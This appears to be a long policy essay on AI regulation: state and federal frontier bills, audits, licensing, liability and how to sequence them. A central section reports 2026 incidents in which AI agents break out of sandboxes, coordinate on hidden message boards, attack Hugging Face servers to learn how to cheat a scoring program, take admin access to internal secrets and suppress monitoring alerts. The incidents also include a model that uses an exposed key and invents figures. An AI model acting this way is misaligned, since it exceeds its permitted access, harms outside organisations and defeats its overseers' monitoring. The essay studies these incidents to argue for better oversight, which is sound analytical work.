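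Federal preemption of state laws could also divide supporters of these measures. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely might accept a strong federal audit law even if it cancelled state rules on chatbots or hiring. A civil rights group would probably consider that a terrible bargain. Groups that support the same measures for different reasons can therefore form a coalition but still split during negotiations.

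### How much is due to the same people and texts?

Laws may also be similar because the same people helped shape them. According to CSIS, the frontier texts developed together from autumn 2023 to 2025, and many of the same people were involved. Bengio publicly supported S.B. 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the European code of practice. Rishi Bommasani helped write the report that Governor Newsom commissioned and was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same advocacy groups took part on both continents, some with funding from the same philanthropists. The companies that commented were also largely the same, because few can afford to build frontier models.

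Copying is a convincing explanation for the shared details, since independent drafters would probably not all choose 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue and 50 deaths. It also has practical advantages, because a company can comply with similar laws more easily and a legislator can point to a text that has already survived debate. But people shouldn't count three state acts as three independent judgements that the measures work, because if the first drafters made a mistake, the others may have copied it.

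Shared authorship explains less of the agreement between proposals for near-term and catastrophic risks. Different organisations with different priorities wrote *Zero Trust AI Governance*, yet it also includes outside audits, disclosure and reports of serious risks. Narayanan and colleagues describe their proposal as partly a response to industry's, but a group replying to an opponent has little reason to copy a measure it considers useless.

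### Does the overlap survive because stronger measures do not?

A final bill can make its supporters look more united than they were. Suppose one group proposes ten measures against near-term harms, another proposes ten against catastrophic risks, and four are on both lists. Both groups then support four of the 16 different measures, or 25%. If opponents defeat ten of the 12 measures that only one group supports, the overlap rises to four of the remaining six, or 67%, without anyone changing their mind.

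CSIS reports that state frontier AI bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk and protected whistleblowers, but the final act contains neither provision. After California passed its milder law, other states moved quickly towards the same text, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

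Opposition cannot have created all the agreement, because experts already agreed on many of these measures in May 2023, before any legislature had weakened a frontier bill. But opposition does affect which of the agreed measures become law. Third-party audits were among the most popular measures in both surveys, yet legislators in California and New York removed them. The acts in those states therefore contain less than the experts agreed on and are a poor guide to how much people on either side would accept.

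Companies' preferences are part of the reason. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from AI companies gave the whole list an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.16 from academics and 1.36 from people in civil society. But company respondents gave notifying a government before deployment an average of only 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5. The groups were small and this difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence, but it fits a common pattern in which companies readily accept duties they can carry out themselves and resist those that give others a say in a release.

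### Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

The two sides may want many of the same measures, but they are still suspicious of each other. Some critics think that warnings about future catastrophes do harm. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that fear of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, and helps companies to influence regulation.

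Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

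These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people worry less about the other. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants saw a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas critics are worried about years of news coverage. Critics can also accept the results and reply that a legislative committee with time for one more hearing has to choose which danger to address, even though people can worry about both at once.

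Evidence on legislatures is mixed. California seems to have addressed both kinds of risk, since Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025 and, a month later, a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In Europe, legislators postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring software while the rules for frontier models stayed in force. Colorado also delayed its act on automated decisions. The main reasons for these delays were late technical standards in Europe and business opposition in Colorado. Fear of catastrophe had little to do with either delay, although the pattern looks like displacement.

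Britain provides the clearest case of an institution choosing between the two kinds of risk. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. British regulators can still deal with discrimination, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

Stix and Maas accept that attention is limited but think that fighting over it makes matters worse, because policymakers may start to treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. They compare three earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, on this account, lost a chance to shape policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for altering DNA, and scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty. Three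 chosen examples can't establish that unity causes success. Asilomar also shows that a narrow agreement can succeed by postponing the questions that some people care about most, since its organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

Near-term harms can also draw attention away from catastrophic risks. In the review of the chatbot company, 1,200 mishandled conversations a week would lead to complaints, lawsuits and news stories, while the risk of model theft would lead to none until a theft occurred. A busy regulator might spend the whole review on the filter and never try to break into the company's systems. Legislators could prevent this by giving each kind of test its own staff and budget, while letting both teams use the same records.

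## Are these measures enough against catastrophic risks?

No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe as American state laws define one, so nobody can test the five measures against a real case. The closest cases are several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. The damage was limited, but the agents were acting outside their developers' control. In the best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face, the developer did not notice for days.

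### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. It gave many of the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May one agent left a note for others in an internal system for storing software, which the agents gradually turned into a message board. By 26 May an agent had also used the system to reach the internet.

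OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw one agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the storage system. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The people leading the response did not realise how the agents had been using the board to cooperate, and the tests resumed.

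By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were stuck began to look for help outside OpenAI, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

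In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later identified 1,200 agents that had used the board and 700 that had joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers by cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents declined to take part and called the attack unethical, but that did not stop the others.

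Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced the stolen login details and told law enforcement. When the company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model had carried it out. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

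Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's internal network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alarm that day finally led to an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details, Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

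OpenAI then isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and extended its monitoring. A group of state attorneys general demanded that it stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were under control, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He called its conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

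### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to reach it.

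In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of its own and a new policy for reporting them, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In one, a user asked a model about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up.

In October OpenAI disclosed four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also became public late. Bonta puts the total at 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*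 (2026).

### What did each measure do?

The table applies the five measures to the Hugging Face breach. The last column is a judgement about what might have helped, because the events of July can't be repeated to test it.

| Measure | Did it apply? | What it did | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | Yes, OpenAI had a detailed one | Neither prevented nor detected the breach | A monitor for every internal run, and a rule saying who must stop a run and when |
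| Pre-deployment assessment | The breach happened during a capability test | Gave the agents the occasion for the attack | An assessment of the dangers of the test itself |
| Security standards | OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but no law set a standard for containing agents | Failed when agents found unknown flaws | Several layers of isolation, so that one flaw would not be enough |
| Independent audit | No law required one | Outside investigators documented part of the breach afterwards | An auditor with access to internal systems before July |
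| Federal privacy law | None existed | Nothing | At most, less personal data within the agents' reach |

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so they should do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one. An alarm is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff decided not to. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alarms addresses that failure. The monitors also need protection from the agents themselves. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

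OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Even if this had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, that could still have been too many, because a single agent found the login details and shared them with the rest. Testers also often have to remove safeguards to measure capabilities, and better isolation would make that less dangerous to outsiders.

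Anthropic's break-ins would probably have been easier to prevent. A security standard could have required someone to check before each test whether the models could reach the internet, at almost no cost.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was useful but narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. But OpenAI asked them to analyse only events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The public record of how managers missed those warnings therefore comes mainly from the company.

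A check before release would not have prevented the attack, because the main model was for internal use only. Such checks are still useful against misuse, but any rule meant to prevent loss of control also has to cover training and internal testing.

Hugging Face's own defences contained the attack on its systems. A specialist AI company may be able to do this, but a small hospital or water company might not. Policymakers should therefore also help likely victims defend themselves, whatever rules they set for developers.

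### A base for stricter rules

One view is that these measures are a sound start because they give governments the knowledge and institutions they would need for stricter measures. An official who has never seen a developer's internal records can't sensibly decide when to halt a training run. The reports on the Hugging Face attack also show that disclosure can be useful, since other developers can now look for message boards like the one OpenAI's agents built, and regulators know to ask which internal runs have monitors.

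The measures are also politically feasible. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress could pass the measures while it argues about licences. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

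But a modest law is useful as a base only if legislators build on it in time, and they may consider the problem solved once they have passed it. Congress has moved slowly even on modest measures. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, and none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If the company is right, legislators may not have several years to learn from disclosures before taking the next step.

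Much of what is known also still depends on what developers choose to share. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public information, plus some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Requiring developers to give regulators specified internal records would leave less room for such disputes.

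### The case for stronger measures

People who consider the measures too weak point out that nobody outside a company has clear legal power to stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Disclosing a danger doesn't remove it, and an audit may come too late. These gaps matter most for catastrophes, because no later penalty can undo them.

Competition makes voluntary limits unreliable. If five developers each have an 80% chance of keeping a promise to pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The real chance could be lower, because each company has less reason to wait once another breaks its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause and gave this kind of pressure as a reason.

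**Licensing.** In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Under a blueprint OpenAI had published eight days earlier, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint.

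Anthropic's version is stronger against misuse by customers. Neither version would have prevented the July attack if it applied only to releases. A licence for all training would be far more intrusive, and officials would have to judge models that don't exist yet. A narrower option is to license the facilities where developers test dangerous capabilities, as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Inspectors could check each facility's isolation and monitoring without deciding which models a company may build.

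**Power to halt development.** The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down. A power to halt development depends on good monitoring and fast reports. OpenAI was able to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, so it had mainly lacked the knowledge that it needed to. The government could not have ordered a halt earlier either, because Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it told law enforcement.

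Officials could also abuse such a power to punish a company they dislike. Congress could reduce this danger by defining the grounds narrowly, making each order expire within weeks and giving the company a quick hearing in court.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm without waiting for a regulator to write detailed rules. Existing law already provides some of this incentive, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. But the court could count many more violations, and Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. He is also seeking an order requiring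 better monitoring and secure test environments, which could matter more than the money.

Liability is less suited to catastrophes. No company owns enough to compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and it can't pay more than it owns. Two harms that would both bankrupt a company therefore give it the same financial reason for caution, even if one would kill a thousand times more people. Compulsory insurance could help with large accidents, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base their prices on.

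On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Some campaigners want to go further. The group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

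An agreement could overcome the competition problem because no company would have to stop alone. But members would need to verify each other's compliance, and auditors can't yet rule out secret training runs. An American agreement would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. A ban also needs a workable definition of the systems it covers. The definition in the summary of Sanders's bill includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but experts could disagree about whether a model qualifies if it excels at mathematics but fails at simple office work. A short pause that ends when developers meet listed security conditions would be easier to define and verify than a permanent ban.

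### The case against the measures

Other critics think even the incremental measures are premature or too costly. President Trump said strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration's national policy framework of March 2026 is milder. K&L Gates describes it as sceptical of detailed rules that add to the burden on companies without a clear benefit.

The cost of audits alone doesn't justify Trump's prediction. The draft Great American AI Act would require an audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If each audit cost $1 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of it on audits, compared with 0.01% for a company with $20 billion. The smaller company's share is 40 times larger but still modest. Delays could cost much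 more, especially if qualified auditors are scarce and serve their largest clients first.

Khan compares the duties to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leading companies. Revenue thresholds spare most small firms, but incumbents can gain another advantage if they help write the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with frontier developers, using measurements they supply. A test suited to the largest companies' systems could make a rival's different approach look unsafe. CAISI needs the developers' expertise, so Khan proposes publishing the methods, having others validate them independently and leaving the final decision to CAISI.

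The objection about false assurance has better evidence. OpenAI ranked first in Wang and colleagues' scoring of voluntary commitments less than a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The score measured disclosure, and anyone who took it as a measure of control over internal agents would have been badly misled.

This is a good reason for auditors to say exactly what they examined and what they had to take on trust, but a weaker reason to have no audits. Without audits, companies would still make public promises about safety, and customers would have even less chance of finding out whether companies kept them.

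### Which steps have to come first?

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that it lists its steps without making clear that they have to happen in order. Auditors need standards, and useful standards for dangerous capabilities need reliable evaluations. There is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. There are also too few qualified assessors. Congress can write all these duties into one act, but the later ones won't work until the things they depend on exist.

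The greatest danger is that Congress overrides state laws before the federal rules work. Overriding state laws is quick, but settling the definitions in federal rules can alone take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

A better order would be:

1. Keep state laws in force and begin with duties that need no new science, such as whistleblower protection, published frameworks and a complete list of internal runs and their monitors. Companies should also report listed events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, even if nobody was hurt.
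2. Give CAISI permanent legal status, money and staff. Khan points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private market.
3. Develop evaluations and test them on records of past incidents, including the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. CAISI should then publish as much of the methods as it safely can.
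4. Make the evaluations compulsory. If CAISI misses a deadline, it should get a short extension, and the developer should not get automatic permission to release. Private auditors could take on more of the work as the number of models grows.
5. Override state laws only after an independent body has confirmed that the federal system works.

The first step could include a narrow emergency power to halt a run, because an official doesn't need a benchmark to recognise that an agent is attacking a hospital. The power to refuse a release because a model is too capable should wait until the fourth step, when there is a tested way to measure the capability.

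This sequence would take several years, and a dangerous model could arrive before the evaluations are ready. The emergency power covers only part of that gap, since it would depend on somebody noticing the danger in time. The sequence is still safer than the one in the Great American AI Act draft. That draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current yearly budget. But it would suspend state laws on AI development for those three years, when the federal system would be least ready to replace them. If Congress didn't renew the federal audit duties, they would then expire, perhaps just as auditors had learned to carry them out.
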